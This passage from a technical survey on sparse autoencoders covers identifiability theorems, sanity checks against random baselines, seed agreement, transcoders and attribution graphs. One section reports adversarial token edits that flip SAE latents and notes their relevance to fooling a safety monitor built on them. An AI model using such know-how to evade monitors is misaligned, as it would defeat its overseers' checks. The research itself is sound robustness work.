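Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every activation. An SAE instead uses a single learned encoder for all activations, a shortcut researchers call amortised inference. The accuracy lost by doing this is called the amortisation gap.

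O'Neill and Klindt earlier studied different ways of amortising on inputs that resemble the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested new combinations of features. In their simplest case, features 1 and 2 occur together in training, as do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 occur together only in the test. A classifier has to tell from the latents whether feature 1 is above 0.5, though in training it could have relied on feature 2 instead.

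Given the true dictionary, per-input optimisation led to about 97% accuracy on new combinations, even with 10,000 features, so the necessary information was present. SAEs did much worse, and more training data didn't close the gap. Keeping an SAE's dictionary but replacing its encoder with per-input optimisation hardly helped, because the directions in the dictionary, which the encoder had helped to train, were wrong.

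Classical dictionary learning found better directions, but only at small scale. With up to 500 features, it reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear classifier on the raw activations. With 10,000 features, it also failed to find the right dictionary.

On the language model Gemma 2 2B, the classical method averaged 95.8% over eight text classification tasks, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. The method runs at this size, with 16,384 directions, which is encouraging. But the test texts resembled the training texts, so these scores don't measure how the method handles new combinations of concepts in language.

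### Curved features and flat boundaries

Every theorem so far assumes that an activation is a sum of feature directions. Some language models instead represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Suppose a feature is a circle like this, but can take any position on it. An SAE that can use only one latent per activation has to approximate the circle with separate directions. With seven evenly spaced directions, the average squared error is about 6.5% of the activation's squared length, and with 14 it is about 1.7%. Adding more latents keeps reducing the error, but there is no correct number of latents. If the SAE can use two latents at once, any three evenly spaced directions reconstruct the whole circle exactly, and there is no reason to prefer one set of three over another.

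The encoder also assumes that a flat boundary separates the activations with a feature from those without it, because a ReLU latent is active only on one side of such a boundary. This assumption fails even for the triangle when up to two features can be active at once, in any amounts. The activations without feature 1 lie in the 120-degree wedge between w₂ and w₃, and those with it fill the other 240 degrees, but one side of a line can cover at most 180. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out more generally that a boundary that is flat in terms of the features need not stay flat once the network has compressed them into fewer dimensions.

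The choice between ReLU and TopK also determines what shape of feature the SAE can detect. If TopK keeps the two largest readings even when one of them is negative, latent 1 is active in exactly the right 240 degrees, but its value is still wrong and is negative near the edges of that range.

### Making two runs agree

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) has a more modest goal, calling an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data produce nearly the same dictionary and latent values, up to order and sign. Such agreement is necessary for finding the true features, because two different answers can't both be right, but it isn't sufficient, because two runs could make the same mistake, such as absorbing border collies in the same way.

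Two encoders can share a dictionary and still have no active latents in common for the same activation. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and two directions between them, each tilted from one axis towards the other by the same small angle. The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions and also a multiple of the sum of the tilted two, so one encoder can use the first pair while the other uses the tilted pair.

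Their theorem excludes such cases with conditions on the trained SAEs:

- For any two activations, the directions active in either one must be well separated as a group.
- Every latent must occur in varied company, and the amounts must vary enough to reveal every direction.
- The latent values must be the best possible ones for the set of active latents.
- The reconstruction error must be small on every activation.

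Under these conditions, the difference between two runs goes to zero as the error does. The first condition is a weaker form of the classical one, which covers every possible group of directions and is impractical to check. The weaker form covers only groups that occur, so it can be estimated from samples.

After a conference accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues began working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate the proofs into Lean, a language that lets software check each step. They found that the original condition on varied amounts was too weak. The proof needed varied examples that all had the same active latents within each of the two SAEs, but the condition guaranteed this only for the first SAE. A stronger condition repaired the theorem.

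The error condition is a bigger obstacle in practice. With 40 active latents and activations of length 1, as in the paper's experiments, the theorem allows an error of at most roughly 0.01. The lowest mean squared error reported for the language model Pythia-160M was 0.148, which corresponds to an error of almost 0.4, so the theorem gives no guarantee for that SAE.

It did suggest three changes to a TopK SAE. The first allows negative latent values, the second adds a penalty on poorly separated directions, and the third repeats the encoding step five times, much like the repeated readings in the triangle. Nelson and colleagues measured agreement between two runs by dividing the number of latents active in both by the number active in either.

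| SAE | Agreement on synthetic data | Agreement on Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| With negative values | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| With the separation penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| With repeated encoding as well | 1.00 | 0.38 |

The synthetic data included negative amounts, so an ordinary TopK SAE was bound to do badly. Once the SAE could use negative values, per-input optimisation on its dictionary raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.91. The encoder was the main problem here, unlike in the tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues. The two results are consistent if a better encoder helps only once the dictionary is good.

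Repeated encoding was almost perfectly stable on synthetic data, but on Pythia-160M it gave less agreement than any other method, including the ordinary one, even though its reconstruction error was the lowest. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation caused this.

### Which assumptions can be checked

Researchers can measure a trained SAE directly, but the theorems about recovery also make assumptions about the model's true features, and those assumptions are much harder to test.

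| Assumption | What researchers can check in a language model |
|---|---|
| Activations are sums of feature directions | They can find counterexamples, such as circular features, but can't confirm it for every feature |
| Few features are active at once | They can count active latents, but that number depends on their own choice of k or λ |
| Any given pair of features rarely meets | They can count how often labelled concepts co-occur |
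| The true directions are well separated | They can measure only the learned directions |
| There are as many latents as features | They can't, because the number of features is unknown |
| The reconstruction error is close to zero | They can measure it, and it is usually far from zero |

Well-separated learned directions are weak evidence that the true feature directions are well separated. For example, the directions of individual neurons are exactly at right angles, yet most neurons in a language model don't correspond to single features. Counting how often concepts occur together in labelled text is more informative, because it doesn't depend on an SAE. If the model has features for both a general concept and its special cases, the co-occurrence condition fails, because the general feature is active whenever a special-case feature is.

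## Do trained sparse autoencoders pass tests on real networks?

Since a language model's true features are unknown, researchers have to test its SAEs indirectly. One way is to change something that should matter, such as the SAE's learned weights or the model's training, and see whether the usual scores fall. Another is to pick a concept in advance and compare how well the SAE and simpler methods detect or control it.

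### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with synthetic data made from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They set each SAE's number of latents and sparsity to match the data. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and BatchTopK had a latent close to only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

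This test is hard because 100 dimensions are barely enough even for an ideal decoder. The formula behind the earlier estimate of 920 dimensions for a million features gives about 101 here. Still, TopK's success with equally common features shows that the right dictionary could be found. TopK's advantage may depend on knowing the right k. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, summarised by Lamsiyah and colleagues, TopK recovered 98.4% of 128 features with k set to 20, but only 23.4% with k set to 50.

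For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions keep their random starting values and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length 1.)
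- With a frozen encoder, the encoder's weights stay random, so training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs near the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active at a time.

| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
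| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The detection test picks the latent that best separates texts with and without a concept, then trains a classifier on that latent alone. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test might, for example, replace latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. Its score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

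Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the handicapped SAEs match the fully trained ones. But their headline comparison takes the best baseline score on each measure, 0.69 from the frozen decoder and 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline reaches both. Across all models and layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used three runs, so the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

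The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 at right angles to it, and training determines where that component points. That is large compared with the cosine similarity of about 0.02 that is typical of two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen decoder has essentially no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but this doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and with a fully frozen decoder it was 0.55.

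Label scores have a similar problem. Labels predicted with 90% accuracy whether a passage activates a latent in the fully trained SAE, and with 88% accuracy in the soft-frozen one. But the soft-frozen SAE's encoder, which determines when a latent is active, is fully trained. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 70%.

The editing test has a different weakness, which is that an edit that changes nothing could score about 0.5, because half of the score rewards leaving other facts alone. One frozen-decoder SAE for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and detected concepts no better than chance, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. This result supports the main point as Korznikov and colleagues present it, which is a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves.

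### Models with random weights

When Cunningham and colleagues tested labels on randomly chosen passages, SAE latents still outscored neurons and random directions. But all these comparisons used the same trained model, so they couldn't show whether good labels depend on the model having learned anything.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on each model and on random versions of it. One version was the model before training, and in others they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so repeated words got different inputs. Another language model then wrote labels for 100 latents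 per SAE and used the labels to predict which tokens activated each latent.

The control scored close to chance. The trained and random models often had similar scores, especially the larger models. The scores differed more in the smallest models, in line with Bricken and colleagues' result for a one-layer model.

One possible explanation is that a random network preserves sparse structure that is already in its input. If an activation is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, multiplying it by any matrix W gives

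x₁(Ww₁) + x₂(Ww₂) + …

The directions change but the amounts don't, so the sum is as sparse as before. Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random layers seemed to preserve sparsity or even increase it. An SAE can therefore find latents for individual words even in a network that has learned nothing. For example, one latent in a random version of the largest model was active on "small".

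So a random model's latents can have accurate labels, and in a sense the SAE has correctly described a very simple computation. The similar averages undermine only the inference that latents with good labels reflect learned computation. Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models differ in how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, while in random models most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Heap and colleagues also point to earlier work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't correspond to any single input token.

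### SAEs trained from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

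Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, each with about 32,000 latents, shared 42% of them. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared 30%. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight.

Unshared latents can have good labels too. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On average, though, latents that recurred in more SAEs had better labels.

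Agreement depends on how the SAEs are trained. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found an overlap above 90%. Longer training also increased agreement, while adding latents or allowing more of them to be active reduced it. Paulo and Belrose also learned that every SAE in the *Gemma Scope* collection started from the same random seed, so researchers who compare SAEs within that collection may find more agreement than they would between independently trained SAEs.

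Larger SAEs agreed less between runs than smaller ones did. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the disagreement, that a model may have far more features than an SAE has latents, so two runs could find different true features. Each dictionary would then be incomplete but not wrong, and we would expect larger SAEs to agree more.

A better reply, given in the title of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), is that individual directions can differ between runs even if groups of them span the same space. For example, any three evenly spaced directions can reconstruct the circle for the days of the week. If two SAEs learn sets rotated 60 degrees apart, the closest pairs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so the SAEs share no latents by the rule above. This reply supports using an SAE to describe the space, but not treating every latent as a separate feature.

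Similar directions also don't guarantee similar effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether ablating matched latents has the same effect on the output of the image model DINOv2. The share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Prompts with one changed token

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) looked for small changes to a prompt that alter its active latents. They tested SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B on pairs of unrelated prompts, such as a harmful request and a harmless one. They changed a prompt by replacing one token or adding one at the end. In some attacks they tried to move the active latents as far as possible from the original ones, and in others to make them resemble those of the unrelated prompt. They also tried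 to turn a chosen latent on or off.

Most kinds of attack worked without changing the model's own activations much. In one example, replacing a single token doubled the overlap between the active latents of two unrelated prompts.

Thresholds could cause this kind of failure. If a latent has a threshold of 0.3 and its reading drops from 0.31 to 0.29, its value drops from 0.31 to 0. A monitor that checks only whether the latent is active would register a change from active to inactive, even though the activation had hardly changed.

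Li and colleagues assume that a small edit to the text changes its meaning only slightly. That isn't always true, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and some of their prompts had only five to ten tokens. But an edit that changed the meaning a lot should also have changed the model's activations, so such edits probably don't explain most of the result.

A more serious limit is that the search looks for the worst possible change, so it doesn't measure how often latents fail on ordinary text. The worst case does matter if someone is trying to fool a safety monitor. But even if the search finds nothing, that doesn't show a latent is safe, because ruling out every possible change requires a certificate.

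### Comparisons on concepts chosen in advance

If researchers already know which concepts a task involves, they can build a dictionary for those concepts and use it as a standard. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) did this for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the language model GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Earlier research had found the parts of the model that complete such sentences and three properties of the sentence that they depend on: the answer, the repeated name and the order of the names.

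The method needs only averages. The vector for "Mary" as the answer is the average activation over sentences with that answer, minus the average over all sentences. The activation for any sentence is then roughly

h ≈ average + u(answer) + u(repeated name) + u(order),

where each u is the vector for the property's value in that sentence. To change the answer from Mary to John inside the model, subtract u(Mary) and add u(John).

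Makelov and colleagues tested whether the model could still do the task when reconstructions replaced its activations, whether editing a few latents could change one property without changing the others, and whether the latents' labels matched their effects. TopK SAEs were competitive with the supervised dictionary at separating and controlling the properties, and so were gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. SAEs trained on ordinary text also had interpretable latents for the task, but only SAEs trained on sentences from the task edited about as well as the supervised dictionary. This is good evidence that SAEs can find parts that matter to a computation, but it comes from one narrow task in a small model, and someone had to identify the three properties first.

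The obvious alternative to an SAE for detecting a known concept is a probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. An SAE calculates its latents from the same activations, so it can only make information already in them easier to find. This should help most when labelled examples are scarce.

Results depend heavily on which probe the SAE is compared with. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a study of Gemma models that reported good results for classifiers using SAE latents compared with classifiers using only the last token's activation. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a stronger baseline, a probe that learns how much weight to give each token's activation, the SAE's apparent advantage shrank. The two studies also differ in other ways, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

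SAEs compare even less favourably on steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to a model's activations as it writes. CLaS-Bench, a benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, measures whether steering makes Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language and stay relevant to the question. One simple way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation for other text from the average for text in the chosen language. Directions calculated this way from the activations themselves scored 84.5, while the same method applied to SAE latents scored 42.3.

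The SAE's directions may not have caused this large gap. The result for plain activations came from layer 20 and the SAE result from layer 25, because the methods had different layers available and the benchmark reports each method's selected setting. A fair test of the directions would use the same layer and selection procedure for both. For someone who just wants the model to answer in French, the simpler method is still the better choice.

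In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each SAE's label scores with how well it steered the model. A language model judged whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. In a random pair of these SAEs, the one with the better label scores also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

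Wang and colleagues then chose latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's predictions for the next token. This improved steering scores by about 53% over the best earlier selection rule. Among latents chosen this way, label scores no longer predicted how well they steered. So poor steering results for SAEs are partly due to poor choices of latents, and a clear label is not a good guide to choosing them.

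Korznikov and colleagues cite a March 2025 progress update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and, as a result, gave SAE research a lower priority.

### What an edit can establish

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, the 2024 paper by Makelov, Lange and colleagues, gives a counterexample showing that a successful edit doesn't prove a model uses a feature. In the three-coordinate version described earlier, the output is the second coordinate plus the third. Copying A's component along (1, 1, 0) into B made B's output match A's, even though the outputs normally differ only because of the third coordinate.

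Ablation doesn't reveal the mistake. Removing the component along (1, 1, 0) changes A's activation from (2, 0, 1) to (1, −1, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. The direction now looks both sufficient and necessary for the output, but the unmodified network doesn't use it.

We can find the mistake by splitting the direction into its first and second coordinates. Copying either alone from A to B leaves the output at 0, whereas copying the third raises it to 1. The misleading edit changes the output only by connecting the first two coordinates, a pathway the network wasn't using.

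In a real network nobody labels the coordinates, so the equivalent check requires using the weights of later layers to see which parts of the activation those layers ignore. As further controls, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend using replacement values that occur naturally, which would rule out the edit above because the second coordinate is zero for both inputs. They also recommend making edits of the same size in unrelated directions and measuring behaviour that the edit shouldn't affect.

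SAEs may be less prone to this error than methods that search for directions with a large effect, because a component that never varies in the data doesn't improve the reconstruction. But researchers bring back some of the risk if they pick latents by their effect on the output.

Reconstruction error causes a separate problem, which we can see in the triangle. With features 1 and 2 both active in amount 1, the activation is w₁ + w₂ and the SAE reconstructs it as ½w₁ + ½w₂. Suppose we want to remove feature 1 by setting its latent to zero. Putting the edited reconstruction into the model leaves only ½w₂, so the edit has also removed half of feature 2. The error-preserving edit described earlier uses

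h′ = h + W_dec(f′ − f),

where f′ is the edited list of latent values. This gives ½w₁ + w₂. Feature 2 is now intact, but half of feature 1 is still there, because the latent reported only half of it. Error-preserving edits therefore make it clear what changed, but they can't correct a latent that misreads its feature.

A well-controlled edit can show that changing one part of the activation, by a given amount and on given inputs, changes the output in a certain way. That is enough if the goal is to control the network's output. Explaining how the unmodified network works also requires evidence that the part normally varies with the concept and that later layers normally respond to it.

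### Finding concepts nobody was looking for

Probes and supervised dictionaries both require researchers to name the concept first. An SAE doesn't, and this is the best argument for using one. To train a probe for the user's nationality, for example, a researcher must already suspect that the model tracks it. *Position*, the 2025 paper on SAEs as tools for discovery, makes this argument for SAEs, and Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a reusable set of latents can help with exploration even when probes detect known concepts better.

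Discovery also requires less of the SAE. A latent can lead researchers to a useful hypothesis even if it isn't unique and doesn't appear in every run, as long as they then test the hypothesis by other means. Disagreement between seeds becomes a practical problem, because one SAE will lack interpretable latents that another would contain. It therefore makes sense to train several. Given the results on random models, researchers should still check that a latent isn't just a detector for one word before treating it as a discovery about what a model has learned.

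Better training may answer some of the criticisms. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with longer training and with L1 penalties, but longer training won't fix absorption, because absorption can lower the loss. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE should also train the three handicapped versions for comparison. A large, stable advantage over them on every measure would be much stronger evidence than a high score alone.

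### Which claims the tests challenge

| Test | Claim it challenges |
|---|---|
| Synthetic features | Recoverability: good reconstruction means that the SAE has found the true features |
| SAEs with random parts | Recoverability: high scores on standard benchmarks are enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features |
| Models with random weights | Mechanistic faithfulness: accurate labels show that the latents reflect computation the model has learned |
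| Different seeds | Recoverability: one SAE gives the complete and only correct list of features |
| One changed token | Semantic interpretability: a latent's label stays reliable when someone is trying to fool it |
| Supervised dictionaries | None: the results support behavioural utility on one task |
| Stronger probes | Behavioural utility: SAE latents detect known concepts better than the original activations do |
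| Steering | Behavioural utility: SAE latents, or those with the clearest labels, are the best directions for control |
| The 2024 counterexample | Mechanistic faithfulness: a successful edit shows how the unmodified model produces its output |

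## Can features from different layers be joined into an account of the computation?

SAEs at two neighbouring layers give two lists of latents, but the lists don't show how the model gets from the first to the second. That step is computed by the model's own layer, which neither SAE contains.

A layer of a language model has two parts, and both add their output to the residual stream. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, in proportions called the attention pattern. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token position separately, with a nonlinear function between two tables of weights. The nonlinear function makes it hard to link features across layers. Suppose two features feed a third in the next layer:

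y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

y is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 0 if only one of them is. How much x₁ contributes therefore depends on x₂. Accurate labels for all three features wouldn't show that the third detects a combination.

### Estimating the links

We could ablate each feature in turn and see which later features change, but that takes a separate run of the model for every feature. A faster estimate multiplies the change in each feature by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as that feature changes slightly. These estimates may not add up to the output. For example, suppose y is the product of two features. When both features are 1, both gradients are 1, so each feature gets credit for 1 and the total is 2, although y is only 1. When both are 0, both gradients are 0 and neither feature gets credit.

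One remedy averages the gradient along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The gradient is 0 for the first half of the line and 1 for the second, so each feature gets a credit of 1/2, and the credits add up to y. But removing either feature still lowers y by 1, not 1/2.

Samuel Marks and colleagues used estimates of this kind to connect SAE latents into sparse feature circuits. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that these circuits also contain error nodes, which represent the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. Error nodes have no labels, so if one has a large effect, the labelled latents explain only part of the computation.

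### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, instead replaced the nonlinear step with a transcoder, which uses the same equations and loss as an SAE but reads the MLP's input and is trained to reproduce the MLP's output. For the example above, one latent that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is enough, and its weights show the rule directly.

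Leaving attention and normalisation aside, only addition happens between one transcoder's output and the next one's input. Latent i therefore contributes

fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the reading of a later latent j, where fᵢ is the value of latent i, dᵢ is its decoder direction and eⱼ is the encoder row of latent j. The first factor depends on the input and the second only on the weights. On models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

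Transcoders may also find better directions than SAEs. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested both methods on a model with known features. The transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's decoder, even though the SAE had the easier task of reconstructing its own input. A similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the transcoder's directions were still not close to exact.

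### Stacking the replacements

Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer then learns a similar latent each time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoided much of this repetition with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer, but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction at layer ℓ is a sum over all layers up to ℓ:

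ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) f(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) f(ℓ)

On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, the separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to latents in layer 1.

Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's gives a replacement model, which can run on its own. Ameisen and colleagues built one with 10 million latents in total for an 18-layer research model. Its most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of test cases. The test covered only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest predictions and the original's mistakes.

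Errors are easier to see in images. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders. The resulting images kept the original composition, object placement and style, but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

Errors that build up across layers may explain why the 18-layer model had a match rate of only 50% when its reconstruction error averaged about 11.5%. Each transcoder trains on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations that earlier replacements have already changed. Suppose each layer passes on an amount x unchanged, while its transcoder returns 0.9x. Each transcoder is off by only 10% when tested separately on the correct input. With x = 1, the original still has 1 after 17 layers, but the stacked replacements have 0.9¹⁷, or about 0.17.

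Thresholds can make this worse. If each layer passes on 90% of the signal and each latent needs a reading above 0.5, the signal disappears after seven layers, because 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. We therefore can't infer the total error from each layer's average error. Block-by-block verification is an attempt to prove a bound on the total error, and tensor networks avoid the problem because their parts compose exactly.

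### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues deal with these errors by building a new version of the replacement model for each prompt. An attribution graph then shows how this version produces its output:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and replace its MLPs with the cross-layer transcoder.
2. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors, which rescale the activations, at the values from that run.
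3. For each layer and token, add back the difference between the MLP's true output and its reconstruction, as a constant.
4. Calculate the direct effect of each active latent, input token and error node on later latents and on the output. All of these effects are now linear, so a latent's reading (before its threshold) is the sum of its incoming effects.
5. Prune the graph by keeping the nodes and links with the most influence on the output, including influence through other nodes.

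With the default settings, pruning cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10, the number of links by a factor of about 500, and the behaviour explained by roughly 20%.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also explains that after step 3, the new model can match the original's activations exactly on that prompt. This match holds by construction, as h = ĥ + e does for an SAE, so it isn't evidence that the latents are right.

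It also holds only for that prompt. In the chain of layers above, the missing amount at x = 1 is 0.1 per layer, so each corrected layer computes 0.9x + 0.1, which is exactly 1 when x is 1. If we ablate x at the start, the original's output falls to 0, but the corrected layers still add the constants stored for x = 1.

| Layers passed | Original, x = 1 | Replacement, x = 1 | With errors added, x = 1 | Original, x = 0 | With errors added, x = 0 |
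|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.59 | 1 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.35 | 1 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 17 | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |

After 17 layers, the corrected model predicts that removing x will barely matter, when in fact it removes the whole output. (The table ignores thresholds.)

### Adding 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its attribution graph has parallel paths. One works out the last digit, using a latent that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and others estimate the size of the sum. The paths join in latents for sums near 95 and sums ending in 95.

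To test this graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of selected latents in the original model. Suppressing the latents for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, and suppressing those for "ends in 9" changed it to 91. The tens digit stayed the same both times, which supports separate paths for the last digit and the rough size. Substituting the remaining digit for the suppressed one would explain the 8, since 9 plus 9 is 18, but not the 1, since 6 plus 6 is 12. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

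Addition is also an unusually good case for labelling, because researchers can check a latent on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues still mislabelled latents when they used ordinary text alone. They took the latent for 6 plus 9 to represent any sum ending in 5.

### How much the graph leaves out

Error nodes have outgoing links but no incoming ones, so tracing stops there. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much this matters. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from latents or tokens. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that can be traced back to the tokens. The scores below are for one prompt about telephone interviews with patent examiners.

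| Replacement | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

So even with the cross-layer transcoder, 39% of the influence on this output started at error nodes. The replacement scores differ much more than the completeness scores, probably because the paths differ in length. If 80% of the input at every step comes from known sources, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 41% after four.

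On unusual prompts, error nodes can hide nearly all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the refusal. This seriously limits the use of these graphs for investigating attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

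Freezing attention also hides why the model attends to particular tokens. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a latent active on the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

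Inactive latents are also missing by default, though they can matter. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and the name of a well-known person suppresses them. To explain a made-up answer, we'd need to know why these latents were inactive.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, get some of the missing information from the weights. They multiply an SAE latent's decoder direction by the weights that determine which tokens the next attention layer attends to. This estimates whether the latent changes which tokens a given token attends to, or how much attention that token receives from later ones. A latent can have either effect even if it has no clear connection to any word. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, attention effects were strongest in the middle layers.

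The same approach can find latents that act on particular words. In Gemma 2, about a quarter of latents directly promoted a coherent group of words, although this share depends on the thresholds. In 88–100% of pairs, ablating such a latent changed the score of its top word more than ablating a comparison latent did. Liu and Deng picked these latents because their directions pointed at those words, so the result mainly confirms that later layers didn't cancel the effect.

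### The same output by a different mechanism

A transcoder can have no error on a prompt and still work differently from the layer it replaces. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note from Anthropic that he describes as very preliminary, gives a simple example. The layer computes the absolute value of every entry in a list, using two neurons per entry:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

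A transcoder trained on random lists learns the same solution. When Olah made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in about 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a latent just for p, although the original layer has no such part.

Sparsity explains why. The layer's own method needs three active latents for p, but a memorising latent needs only one. For example, it could compute

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

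and write f into the first three outputs. For p, f is 1 and the output is exactly right. Now lower x₃ from 1 to 0.9. The real layer returns 1, 1 and 0.9, but the memorising latent returns 0.9 for all three. An attribution graph for p would show x₃ as a cause of the first output, which in the real layer depends only on x₁. Since the reconstruction of p is perfect, no error node would warn us.

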